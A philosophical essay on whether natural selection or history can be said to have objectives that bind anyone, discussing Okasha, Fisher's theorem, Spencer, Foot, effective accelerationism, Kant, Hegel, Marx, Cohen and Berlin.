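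Selection happens when some variants leave more descendants than others and so become more common. Nothing in this process represents a future state or corrects mistakes on the way to it. Selection can't make a detour, as James's Romeo does when he leaves Juliet's wall to fetch a ladder. It is more like the iron filings pressed against the card, because variants that do worse now leave fewer descendants now, however useful those descendants might have become. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. An engineer would put the fibres behind the cells, as they are in an octopus's eye. But if the intermediate eyes saw worse, animals with them would leave fewer descendants, and a population could reach the better design only by luck.

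Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

Organisms are better candidates for having goals. Biologists say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them, and that a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers because she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha doesn't think the bee really wants anything, since her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid. Her "goal" in such a description is just the function of her behaviour.

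Okasha speaks of goals as well as functions because a function belongs to a single trait, whereas a goal belongs to the whole animal. We can treat an animal as an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, normally its fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. He calls this condition unity of purpose.

Some male fruit flies carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm bearing a Y chromosome, so they produce far fewer viable sperm than other males. The variant spreads because all the surviving sperm carry it. A biologist can't explain its spread by what the fly gains, because the fly gains nothing.

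An ant infected with a certain liver fluke fails it in another way, because no single agent's aims would make sense of everything the ant does. By day it looks for food, which helps the ant. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip with its jaws, where a sheep is likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

In his own review, titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People often have conflicting motives, and we still treat them as agents. He asks why we shouldn't also say that a plant tolerates, or has decided on the whole to put up with, genes that benefit themselves by making it unable to produce pollen. Wilson is right that the unity condition doesn't give an exact point at which to stop treating things as agents. But his description of the plant is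 too easy to give, because it would fit whatever the plant did, just as Dennett's lectern can be said to wish to stay wherever it is.

Unity of purpose isn't enough either. Birch points out that the parts of a watch all work together for one purpose, yet nobody treats a watch as an agent. He suggests that we treat animals as agents because they also behave flexibly, and so face something like a choice between options. Genes don't behave flexibly, and biologists who say that a gene "chooses" to help or cheat its bearer are describing how the proportions of different variants change in a population. Birch thinks this can be a useful fiction, but that it is further from the truth than the talk about ants.

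Others hold that all organisms, including those without nervous systems, literally have agency, and that natural selection can't explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, argue that this view is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. One can agree with them and still think that a hunting cat is trying to catch a mouse. The evidence for that is the cat's behavior and brain activity, and bacteria need not resemble the cat in these respects.

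### Cheats that turned out to be useful

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distrusts even talk of organisms and genes as agents. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he calls the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". He thinks it engages the mental habits we use with other people, and that once we start explaining things by hidden agendas, we become reluctant to accept any other explanation. He borrows the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the result.

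Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists whom this habit had misled. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, tries to supply some. In one, mutants of a bacterium that lives in broth produce a glue, stick together and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then appear that benefit from the oxygen but make no glue. Biologists called them cheats, because the mat falls apart when they multiply.

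Paul Rainey and his colleagues suspected that the cheats might also be how the mat reproduces, since cells that aren't stuck down can drift off and start new mats. In their experiment, groups whose life cycle included the cheats became fitter than groups from which the experimenters removed them. Veit finds the idea almost obvious in hindsight, and thinks the word "cheat" made it harder to think of.

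That is a good reason to be careful with the word "cheat". It is a weaker reason to give up agential thinking, as Veit partly acknowledges, because the mistake may have been choosing the wrong description. Someone who thought of the loose cells as the mat's colonists would also have been thinking agentially, and might have reached Rainey's idea sooner.

A more general worry is that explaining evolution in terms of agents requires someone who gains in the end. Suppose that a kind of helping that lowers the helper's own chances of reproducing is spreading through a population. A biologist who thinks in terms of selfish genes will look for a gene whose carriers help other carriers of the same gene. But two genes, A and B, can both spread if their carriers always pair up with each other, so that carriers of A help only carriers of B and vice versa. We could call the two genes partners, but who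 meets whom explains their success. A biologist who insisted on finding a selfish beneficiary might wrongly predict that the helping would die out.

### Functions, and reasons that nobody had

Talk of functions is less controversial, because philosophers have found a way to explain it without an agent. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z and if Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood. They also make a thumping noise, but they aren't there because of it, so thumping is not their function.

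Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but breathes in the gas and faints before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is there because of the leak, but releasing gas is not the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 account deals with this by requiring a history of copying. Your heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping helps explain why bodies went on producing hearts. The leak was not copied from earlier leaks. The account also explains how a thing can have a function it never performs. A deformed heart that never pumps descends from hearts that did, so it is still supposed to pump.

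This "supposed to" is not an instruction, although it can sound like one. The malaria parasite has parts whose function is to get it into human blood cells. If they work badly, they fail to do what they are supposed to do, and the patient's doctor has reason to welcome the failure.

Dennett goes further than Wright and Millikan and says that evolution produced reasons long before anyone existed to think of them. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, heaves the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the chick will then get all the food its foster parents bring, but neither the chick nor anyone else had that reason in mind. Dennett calls it a free-floating rationale. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks such talk treats nature like a conspiracy. In his view, physics has ruled out purposes altogether, in human affairs as well as in biology.

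Rosenberg's position is hard to accept, because he would have to say that he had no purpose in arguing for it. Dennett seems right that biologists discover something when they work out what the chick's behaviour is for. But this is an explanatory reason. It may also count in favour of pushing out the eggs from the chick's side, if staying alive is good for the chick. It doesn't count in favour of anything for the reed warblers who built the nest and will spend weeks feeding a chick that isn't theirs.

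### How selection can leave everyone with fewer offspring

Selection often raises fitness, but it doesn't have to. People who want to follow evolution usually assume that it is going somewhere good, and rising fitness is the least one might expect of it.

Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each has 3 offspring. If one defects, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. If both defect, each has 1. Offspring behave like their parents. When a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, the average numbers of offspring are

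cooperators: 3*p*

defectors: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

Defectors do better whatever *p* is, so they always become more common. If half the animals cooperate, a cooperator has 1.5 offspring on average and a defector has 3, so the mean is 2.25. Cooperators produce a third of the offspring (0.75 of every 2.25), so only a third of the next generation cooperates. Every animal is now less likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33, and the mean drops to 1.89.

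If this continues, cooperators dwindle towards nothing and the mean falls to 1. If hard winters then killed four in ten young animals of either kind, the original population would still have grown, since 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35. A population of defectors would shrink by 40% each generation and soon die out, even though selection had favoured defectors at every step.

This seems to contradict what the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher, in 1930, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many readers took the theorem to mean that selection always increases a population's mean fitness. Price (1972) explained that Fisher had divided the change in mean fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment, and that the theorem is only about the first part. Grafen writes in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that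 this part "equals the additive genetic variance in fitness", which is the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. When generations are distinct, as they are here, we also have to divide this variance by mean fitness.

To find the part due to selection, we change the proportions of cooperators and defectors but pretend that each kind still has as many offspring as before.

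| | Share who cooperate | Cooperator's offspring | Defector's offspring | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Second, if nothing else had changed | 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Second, as it really is | 1/3 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.89 |

Selection alone therefore adds 0.25 to the mean. The theorem gives the same answer. Half the animals are 0.75 below the mean and half 0.75 above, so the variance is 0.75², or about 0.56, and 0.56 divided by 2.25 is 0.25. But the change in everyone's circumstances takes away 0.61, so the mean falls by 0.36.

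The "environment" here includes the other individuals an organism lives among, and they have changed even though the weather and the food supply have not. Fisher (2019), a present-day biologist with the same surname, argues that we can reconcile the theorem with cases in which traits evolve but mean fitness doesn't rise if we take into account that the social environment evolves too.

The theorem holds very widely on Price's reading, as Birch (2015) explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. But it also holds in our example while the animals are dying out, so it can't show that selection, or each animal, is aiming at high fitness. The biologist Andy Gardner has claimed that the theorem reveals the individual organism's agenda of maximising its fitness. According to Veit, Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

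### Wanting children and wanting fitness

Perhaps the aunt should base her argument on the couple's objectives instead of the process's. She may think that selection has surely given them the objective of reproducing, since it has acted on their ancestors for billions of years and every one of those ancestors reproduced.

Selection doesn't always produce animals that behave as if they wanted as many offspring as possible. Birch gives an example that he traces to the economist Arthur Robson. Animals of one kind all have 9 young in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Animals of another kind have either 8 or 1, but each has its own luck, so about half of them do well every year. An animal of the first kind can expect 5 young and one of the second kind 4.5. Yet over one good year and one bad one, the first kind multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9 and the second by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, so selection will favour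 the second kind even though each of its members can expect fewer young.

We can tell from what people do that they don't aim to maximise their fitness. For most of history, people who wanted sex and felt tenderly towards babies tended to have children and look after them. They didn't need to want descendants as such, and wanting them would have required ideas about heredity that nobody had. When reliable contraception arrived, sex no longer led so regularly to children, and very many people were pleased. If they had wanted to maximise their fitness all along, they would have seen the pill as harmful, and men would be paying sperm banks to take their donations rather than being paid for them.

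Like the delivery robot with its lit porches, people keep desires that used to lead to offspring even when those desires no longer do. That history does not make them desires for offspring. A couple who always use contraception, for example, are not trying and failing to conceive.

Many people do want children, some more than anything else. If that desire runs in families, selection may now be making it more common, since contraception allows people who don't have it to leave no descendants. But wanting children is different from wanting fitness. Parents who adopt usually think they have got what they wanted. Even if the aunt were right that every human being has a deep desire to reproduce, the couple could still have decided against having children because of their health or their work, as people decide against many things they want. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has written a good deal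 about how selection shaped the mind, remarked in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that his genes could go jump in the lake if they didn't like his choice not to have children.

### Spencer and his critics

The aunt could give up all claims about what anyone wants and say that we should do what evolution favours because evolution leads to better things. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued for something like this in *The Data of Ethics* (1879).

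Spencer held that as animals evolve, their behaviour becomes better adapted to keeping them alive. Simple creatures drift about, and most are eaten. More evolved ones find food and shelter and rear their young, and the most evolved help each other. The process reaches its limit in a peaceful society, where everyone can live a long and full life without preventing anyone else from doing so. Spencer observed that people also call this behaviour good, and concluded that good conduct is relatively more evolved conduct. In his earlier *Social Statics* (1851) he had been harsher, opposing state help for the poor partly because it interfered with the natural removal of the unfit.

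The later picture is attractive, but Spencer saw that it needed support. He added that living longer and more fully is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain, which he believed it did. The addition is sensible, but it changes the argument. If evolved conduct is good because it makes people happy, we should judge any policy by whether it makes people happy. Evolution is then at best a clue, and the animals that went extinct because they defected suggest that it is not always a good one.

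T. H. Huxley, a fierce defender of Darwin, attacked the idea that evolution provides a moral standard in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He pointed out that "fittest" suggests "best", though what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. He also observed that evolution had produced our bad impulses along with our good ones, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

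Spencer could answer that he was recommending the most evolved conduct, not whatever survives, and that thieves are less evolved than philanthropists. But he would then need a way to tell which conduct is more evolved, other than his own approval. Survival would not show that thieves are less evolved, because they have existed for as long as property has and show no sign of dying out.

Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process. He compared a society to a garden, which survives only if somebody keeps weeding it. This seems to go too far in the other direction. If the fact that something evolved is no reason to encourage it, it is no reason to resist it either. Parental love and sympathy also evolved, as Huxley admitted, and nobody has a reason to combat those.

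G. E. Moore made a more abstract criticism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" just meant "more evolved", then asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved. Moore concluded that the two terms can't mean the same, because the first question is sensible and the second is silly, and he accused Spencer of sliding from one to the other. He also complained that he couldn't tell whether Spencer thought being more evolved made conduct better or was only a sign that it was better.

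Moore's argument is less powerful than he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, because the words differ in meaning, but water is H₂O. So being good might be the same thing as being more evolved, even if it takes an investigation to find out. Moore did show that Spencer can't settle the question by definition. Spencer would need evidence that goodness and evolution go together, as chemists had evidence that water was H₂O. Lichens and thieves are evidence against this connection.

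In 1943, fifty years after Huxley's lecture, his grandson Julian gave one in the same series at Oxford and took the other side. Julian was a leading biologist and knew that most evolution isn't progress. But he thought that over hundreds of millions of years the most advanced organisms had gained more control over their surroundings and more independence from them. Evolution had eventually produced human beings, who could know things, make art and care about what was right. He held that we should continue this advance, and that it gave ethics a basis outside our personal preferences.

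This may be only the part of evolution that Julian Huxley liked best, rather than its direction. Most living things are still bacteria. Many parasites thrive even though they descend from animals with better eyes and more complicated bodies. Somebody who admired parasites could trace a line of progress ending with the tapeworm through the same history.

C. D. Broad, a philosopher at Cambridge, reviewed the lecture in 1944 and distinguished questions that Julian Huxley had conflated. Broad accepted that knowing how evolution works can help us predict the consequences of our actions, as it does when doctors prescribe antibiotics, but he denied that facts about evolution could tell us which states of affairs are good or bad in themselves. Julian Huxley might have replied that he never meant to do without value judgements. In that case, knowledge and art are worth pursuing because they are valuable,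 and they would have been just as valuable if evolution had been heading away from them when humans appeared.

### Wolves, bees and promises

Philippa Foot tried to derive norms from nature without relying on any direction of evolution. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she starts from the way we judge plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is also defective, since wolves live by hunting together. These judgements depend on how each kind of organism lives, not on what we happen to like.

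Foot thinks judgements about people have the same form. Human beings need to rely on each other's word, much as bees need stings. So somebody who breaks promises whenever it suits him has something wrong with him, as the lazy wolf does.

Foot's position is more careful than Spencer's. By "function" she means the part something plays in the life of the species, not the effect for which selection favoured it, so she can disregard much of evolutionary history. She also says that what is good for human beings goes beyond survival and reproduction. On her view, being unable to have children is a defect in a human body, but choosing not to have them need not be a defect in anyone's will, so her account does not support the aunt.

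A critic can object that what is natural to a species may serve nothing worth wanting. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. This is natural to lions, and a male who spared the cubs would be doing badly by the standards of his kind. Suppose we discovered that men had a similar natural tendency towards their stepchildren. Nobody would think a kind stepfather was defective, and we would want social workers to know about the tendency so that they could protect children from it.

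Foot can reply that her standard for human beings is what they need in order to live well, not whatever is typical of them, and no one needs to kill his stepchildren to live well. That answers the objection, but it makes her theory depend on an idea of living well that we can't get just by observing how human beings behave, as we more or less can with oaks.

John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the power of reason. The wolf accepts that wolves need to hunt in packs, but asks why *he* should hunt today when the others will bring down the deer without him. A fact about what wolves in general need doesn't answer his question. Foot would say that reasoning well, for creatures like us, includes giving weight to such needs, so a person who disregards them is reasoning badly. She may be right, but we would have a better chance of persuading the wolf by pointing to the old wolf with a bad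 leg who has been covering his share of the running. Foot's promise-breaker seems so clearly in the wrong because other people were counting on him, and they would have been wronged even if human beings had no natural way of life.

### The will of the universe

The idea that we should take our direction from nature has returned in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology, and artificial intelligence in particular, to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) says that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe".

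They begin with thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an energy source may adapt to absorb and disperse that energy more effectively, and that this may help explain how life began. The founders take this to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this. They call states and companies "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and see civilisation as a larger one that contains them.

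The exponential comes from a theorem about heat. In a simple form, if a system gives off heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T* while it follows some path, then

probability of the path / probability of the same path in reverse = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is a constant. If *Q* is only ten times *kT*, the path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For a burning match the ratio is too large to imagine, which is why nobody has seen a match unburn.

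But the equation compares a process with its own reversal, so it doesn't imply that the more likely of two different futures is the one that gives off more heat. A dry forest would release an enormous amount of heat if it burned, but it may stand for a century without a spark to ignite it. England needed further assumptions to get from the theorem to his proposal, and the founders need many more to get from his proposal to capitalism.

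They also appeal to Fisher's theorem. As they state it, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that a society should keep as much variety as possible in its companies and technologies, and that regulation slows progress by suppressing that variety. But their argument leaves out changes in fitness that aren't due to selection. The cooperators and defectors varied a lot in fitness, yet their mean fitness fell. Something similar can happen in a market. If factories that dump their waste in a river can undercut those that treat it, the dumpers will expand, and soon every factory, including theirs, will be paying for clean water. A rule against dumping would reduce the variety of factories but leave them all better off.

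The founders have a better argument for markets that doesn't depend on Fisher. They say regulators work with simple models of a complicated world, never have all the information, and can do great damage if the people at the top are corrupt. Hayek said much the same about planners. This is a serious reason to be wary of some regulations, and one can weigh it against the state of the river.

They write that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge this principle and "also help its acceleration". Even if they were right about the physics, they offer very little to connect what the universe favours to what we should do. The word "favours" makes the gap look smaller than it is, because in physics a favoured outcome is just a more probable one. A loaded die favours sixes, but that gives a gambler who has bet on a three no reason to want a six.

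A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because, he explains, the universe wills that her nitrogen and phosphorus return to the soil. His chemistry may all be correct. The founders could object that a dead patient captures less free energy than a living one, so the will of the universe, as they understand it, would favor treatment. But it would be strange to wait for that calculation before treating her, and if it favored letting her die, nobody would change their mind about the doctor.

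They do hint at a more practical reason, suggesting that societies that try to slow down will in the long run lose to those that adapt. If that is true, a government has some reason not to fall too far behind, but it doesn't follow that it should try to speed up the competition. A country that fears losing an arms race, for example, may have good reasons to negotiate an end to it.

Defenders of e/acc can stop appealing to the will of the universe and argue instead that faster technological progress is good for people. The investor Marc Andreessen came close to this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". He wrote that the machinery of technology and markets may be the most pro-human thing there is. This is a much better argument. Vaccines, fertiliser and electric light have done people immense good, and people die when a cure is delayed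 just as they do when a dangerous drug is released. But the argument has to be made for one technology at a time. Someone who favours progress because it helps people has to favour slowing down whenever that would help them more, and we can't work out when that is from thermodynamics.

The restated argument also gives up something the founders cared about. They say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of them look forward to intelligence leaving it behind. If machines replaced us and captured far more energy than we ever did, that would be a success by the standard of the notes, whether or not it was good for human beings.

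The founders could say instead that consciousness is what matters, since they write of carrying its light to the stars. On that view we should want the universe to contain more conscious life, whether or not it is human. This is a claim about what is worth having, and anyone who accepts it would have a reason to help. But then it matters a great deal whether the machines are conscious. The founders tell readers not to worry about unconscious "zombies", because evolution will put them at a disadvantage. They give no evidence for this, and the most numerous organisms on Earth seem to thrive without having experiences. Anyone who wanted a universe full of conscious beings would need to find out whether the machines were conscious before handing it over to them, and that might mean moving more slowly than accelerationists want.

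## History: what it can be said to aim at, and whether that binds anyone

The revolutionary who tells his comrade that history demands something has one advantage over the aunt who appeals to evolution. History consists largely of people trying to do things, so it contains many objectives, whereas natural selection went on for billions of years before any creature had a plan. But he still needs an objective that belongs to history itself, rather than to the people in it, and that gives his comrade a reason to act.

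### Nature's plan

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant suggests that history might resemble marriage statistics. People seem to choose freely whether to marry, yet the number of weddings in a large country follows a steady pattern from year to year. Similarly, history looks like folly and malice up close but might show the slow development of human abilities across the whole species. Since people have no common plan, any plan behind this development would have to be nature's.

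Kant thinks nature works through what he calls our unsocial sociability. People need each other's company, but each wants everything his own way, and the resulting rivalry makes them work and develop talents they would otherwise neglect. He compares them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. States are rivals too, and Kant expects wars, armaments and growing war debts to exhaust them until they form a league that protects even the smallest state.

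Kant is careful about how much he claims. He admits that a history written to show how the world must reach some rational end would seem to be only a romance. In the translation quoted in *The hidden plan of nature* (2009), he proposes that "one can regard" history as completing a plan of nature. He uses the plan as a guiding thread for arranging what would otherwise be a heap of events, and doesn't want it to replace ordinary historians' work. He says experience reveals very little of nature's path, much as astronomers of his day had seen too little of the sun's movement among the stars to plot its course.

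Elsewhere he claims more. Having argued that an animal's organs always have a use, he asks whether it is reasonable to find purposes in all the parts of nature and deny one to the whole. But we can now explain what organs are for by natural selection, without supposing that nature planned them. The inference would be weak anyway, because every shop in a street may have a purpose although the street has none.

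The guiding thread is easier to defend, since a historian has to select events somehow. But Kant's thread runs from Greece through Rome to modern Europe, which he thinks will probably give laws to everyone else, and it includes other peoples only as episodes. A historian who followed the growing power of weapons could arrange the same centuries just as neatly.

Suppose Kant was right about nature's plan, and a king was wondering whether to join the league. Kant says that our own intelligent action may hasten the happy time, so the king could help. But Kant also says that war finally drives states to do what "reason could have told them at the beginning". So the king already had a good reason to join, because his subjects would stop dying in wars. Nature's plan would be a dangerous guide, since war is one of nature's means and a king who tried to help by copying them might invade his neighbour.

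Kant also finds it strange that earlier generations should toil over a building in which only the last will live. A bricklayer in one of those generations may have a reason to do her work well, but it comes from the people who will live there or from those paying her. She would have the same reason if nature had never planned the building.

### Reason and its instruments

Hegel made bolder claims. In the lectures published after his death as *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, he describes world history as progress in the consciousness of freedom. In the ancient East, he says, people knew only that one person, the despot, was free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some people were free, but kept slaves. The Germanic peoples learned from Christianity that everyone is free, though their laws took many centuries to reflect this. This is a crude picture of the East, and Hegel's account of particular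 nations relies on the common prejudices of his time.

People rarely set out to promote freedom in general, but Hegel thinks they advance it by acting on their passions. He compares this to building a house, where fire melts the iron and wind fans the fire, and the finished house keeps out both. Similarly, people who pursue their own interests build up a system of law that restrains them. Their actions often have results they never considered, as when a man sets fire to his enemy's house out of revenge and burns down the whole street.

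Hegel's main example is Julius Caesar, who fought to protect his own position and ended up ruling Rome alone. Hegel thinks that Rome needed this change, and that Caesar carried it out partly from an unconscious impulse. Caesar's enemies then murdered him, but the general idea he had served survived. Hegel calls this the cunning of reason, by which he means that reason uses people's passions for its own ends, and those people suffer for it.

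This sounds as though reason were a person with a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel* (1997), most scholars read Hegel roughly that way for much of the twentieth century. On this reading, which Charles Taylor defended in 1975, spirit is the mind of God, and it becomes fully real and conscious of itself only through human minds. Much in the lectures supports this reading. Hegel says that history's final aim is God's purpose with the world, and that individuals and peoples are the means to a purpose "of which they know nothing".

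Others think that by "spirit" Hegel means the life that human beings share, including their laws, religions and ways of justifying themselves to each other. In Robert Hartman's translation of the lectures (1953), Hegel says that the realm of spirit "consists in what is produced by man". The philosopher Terry Pinkard, who favours this reading, finds progress in the way people's standards for a good reason change. A Roman could justify keeping a slave by showing that he had bought him, and today nobody would accept that reason. Robert Brandom takes the march of reason through history to mean that we can tell a story about how we improved our concepts, without anyone needing to have planned the improvement.

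Baumann (2020), in *Was Hegel an Authoritarian Thinker?*, rejects the second reading and part of the first. She agrees with the older critics that Hegel measures progress by a standard of rationality that doesn't depend on what anyone at the time believes. But she argues that spirit can't make history, because it is a rational, self-conscious social order that fully exists only after a great deal of history has happened. Progress also isn't strictly necessary, because people can act against reason. On her reading, Hegel only expects less coherent societies to be unstable and to give way to more coherent ones.

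These readings differ on whether history has an objective. If spirit is God's mind, history's objective belongs to God, and Hegel is openly making the super-person move. He then needs evidence for that mind other than the events it is supposed to explain. If spirit is our shared life, "the cunning of reason" is a vivid name for the unintended results of what people do. On Baumann's reading, history has a tendency, because societies with certain faults don't last.

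Rome's turn to one-man rule can be explained without supposing that anything aimed at it for two generations, though several people were certainly aiming at it for themselves. The senators who killed Caesar in 44 BC hoped to save the Republic, but within twenty years his great-nephew Octavian was sole ruler. Roman soldiers depended on their generals for pay and land, so whichever general won the civil wars could do as he liked with the state. Killing Caesar removed one general but left the armies as they were. This is a simpler explanation than that Rome was aiming at one-man rule and found another route when it met an obstacle.

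Hegel adds that history gradually turns an unconscious impulse towards freedom into a conscious aim. Something like this does happen. The campaigners who set out to abolish the slave trade in the 1780s were consciously trying to make others free, whether or not anyone in Caesar's day had been. The objective was theirs, and we can understand it from their pamphlets and petitions.

Hegel is close to Bernard Williams on what could move someone to join such a campaign. If I am to exert myself for something, Hegel says, "it must in some way or other be my object". He observes that people increasingly want to judge for themselves whether a cause is good or just before they work for it. He also denies that human beings are mere means, because they share in the final aim through their morality and religion. So even if spirit is a larger mind with an aim, that aim alone wouldn't get anyone to join,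 and the campaigners still had to persuade people that slavery was wrong.

### No person apart

Marx and Engels thought that some of Hegel's followers treated abstractions as people. One of them, Bruno Bauer, wrote about the struggle between Spirit and the Mass as if the two were armies. In *The Holy Family, or Critique of Critical Criticism* (1845), Marx and Engels reply that history does nothing and fights no battles, since living people do all that. For them, history is just the activity of people pursuing their aims, not "a person apart, using man as a means to achieve its own aims".

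The comrade could read this passage, which the book's contents page credits to Engels, back to the revolutionary. The revolutionary might reply with a passage by Marx from the same book. In it, Marx says that what matters is what the working class is and what it will therefore be compelled to do, not what this or that worker, or even the whole class, regards as its aim at the moment.

The passages are consistent if Marx is making a prediction. When a man has lost his savings and his house, his friends can predict that he will have to look for work, even if he has no such plan yet, without attributing a wish to his circumstances. Marx thought the conditions of factory life would leave workers little choice but to overthrow the system. He may have been wrong, but his prediction doesn't treat history as a person. It would be a misreading to take "compelled" as an order and tell a worker who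 doesn't want a revolution that he is failing in his duty.

### Explaining institutions by their effects

If nobody directs history, it isn't obvious why it should have a direction. G. A. Cohen gave the most careful Marxist answer in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). As Wolff (2011) summarises it in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, human productive power tends to grow, and an economic system such as feudalism or capitalism lasts as long as it is the best one for that growth and gives way once it holds the growth back. On this account, laws exist because they protect the economic powers people have under the system.

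These are functional explanations, which explain why something exists by what it does. They seem to reverse cause and effect. If medieval guild rules disappeared because large factories would later produce more cloth, a later event appears to explain an earlier one.

Cohen's solution is that the explanation lies in a fact about the situation beforehand. His explanations rely on generalisations of the form

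(E → F) → E,

which says that if E would bring about F, then E happens. Let E be the growth of large factories and F be cheaper cloth. Even while all the weavers are still in small workshops, it may be true that larger ones would make cheaper cloth. That fact is already there to help explain why the factories come, so no future event has to act on the past.

Wolff reports an objection from Jon Elster, who belonged to the same Marxism discussion group as Cohen. Elster thought that explaining the rise and fall of economic systems by what they do for productive power seems to assume that history has a goal, or that someone outside it ensures that progress continues. He wanted to see the mechanism by which a useful effect keeps its cause in existence.

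An example shows why he asked. Suppose the Protestants and Catholics in a mill town distrust each other, and the mill owners benefit because the workers never strike together. This benefit doesn't show that the distrust exists because it helps the owners, who may just be lucky. That claim would be true if the owners put the two groups on separate shifts to keep them apart, or if mills with united workforces had gone out of business. Without some such mechanism, the benefit does not explain the distrust, and a reader may imagine that capitalism itself is keeping the workers divided.

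Cohen replied by comparing his explanations with those in biology. Naturalists had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because these help them fly, long before Darwin showed how that could come about. Cohen thought that historians could likewise have evidence for a functional explanation before they knew the mechanism. This is right in principle, but the naturalists had thousands of species to compare, while Marxists have only a handful of economic systems.

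Cohen did suggest mechanisms for particular cases. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* describes two that could explain the growth of factories. Employers may see that large factories are more productive and build them for that reason. Or they may build factories for all sorts of reasons, and the large ones survive because they are more productive.

The second mechanism can be powerful even if nobody understands it. Suppose factories make 1% of a country's cloth. Their output grows by 8% a year because they are profitable, while the output of small workshops shrinks by 2%. Each year the ratio of factory cloth to workshop cloth is multiplied by 1.08/0.98, or about 1.10. It starts at 1 to 99, so after *n* years it is

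(1/99) × 1.10ⁿ.

This reaches 1 after about 47 years, when factories make half the cloth, even if every owner has thought only about the next order.

Cohen also tells a story about a poor village whose members live as equals. They want more water on their fields and find that treadmills on the riverbank would supply it. Treading is so unpleasant that nobody volunteers, so the villagers choose treaders by lot and soon need supervisors to keep them working. The village now has classes because they make the treadmills work, though the villagers wanted water, not classes.

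In each of these cases, any objective belongs to someone. Employers who recognise the advantage of a large factory have an objective, but if large factories merely survive better, there is only a tendency. Cohen's explanations therefore don't require the larger person that Marx and Engels had dismissed. But an explanation that gives no mechanism still leaves room for such a person, so Elster's demand for mechanisms is a sensible precaution.

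A mechanism is harder to find for whole societies. Competition can weed out inefficient factories because there are many of them and they fail often, but societies are few and can stay inefficient for centuries. Wolff mentions the objection that productive power declined for long periods, most notably after the fall of the Roman Empire. Cohen and a colleague answered this and other criticisms in detail, but Cohen later said that, while he had not exactly come to think the theory false, he no longer knew how to tell whether it was true.

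Not all Marxists accepted Cohen's account. Sayers (1984), in *Marxism and the Dialectical Method*, objects that it treats society like a clock driven by unchanging human needs. Sayers thinks that conflicts within a society drive it forward and change what people need. This is a serious disagreement about history, but it makes little difference to whether history has objectives, because on both views only people want anything.

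### History as an excuse

People appeal to history after they have acted as well as before. Isaiah Berlin attacked the practice in *Historical Inevitability* (1954). He thought that writers who explain events by impersonal forces, such as the spirit of a nation or the march of a class, encourage us to stop holding individuals responsible. He also argued that if we really believed that everything people do was inevitable, we would have to give up praise and blame, and that hardly anyone who professes the belief tries to live by it.

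An official who took the last sacks of grain from a starving village might explain years later that farming had to be modernised and that the age of the small peasant was over. He may be right, but he still chose to take the grain. He could have left the seed corn or reported less than he found, as officials in other districts sometimes did. If he answers that somebody else would have taken the grain, he is making the same excuse as a burglar's lookout, and appealing to history doesn't make it any better.

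Berlin's larger argument is more doubtful. Many philosophers think people can be responsible for what they do even if everything has a cause. We may know that a man shouts at his children because his own father shouted at him, and still think he should stop. Jacobin also points out that causal claims are often about probability, and that a factor can make cruelty more likely without making it unavoidable for a particular official.

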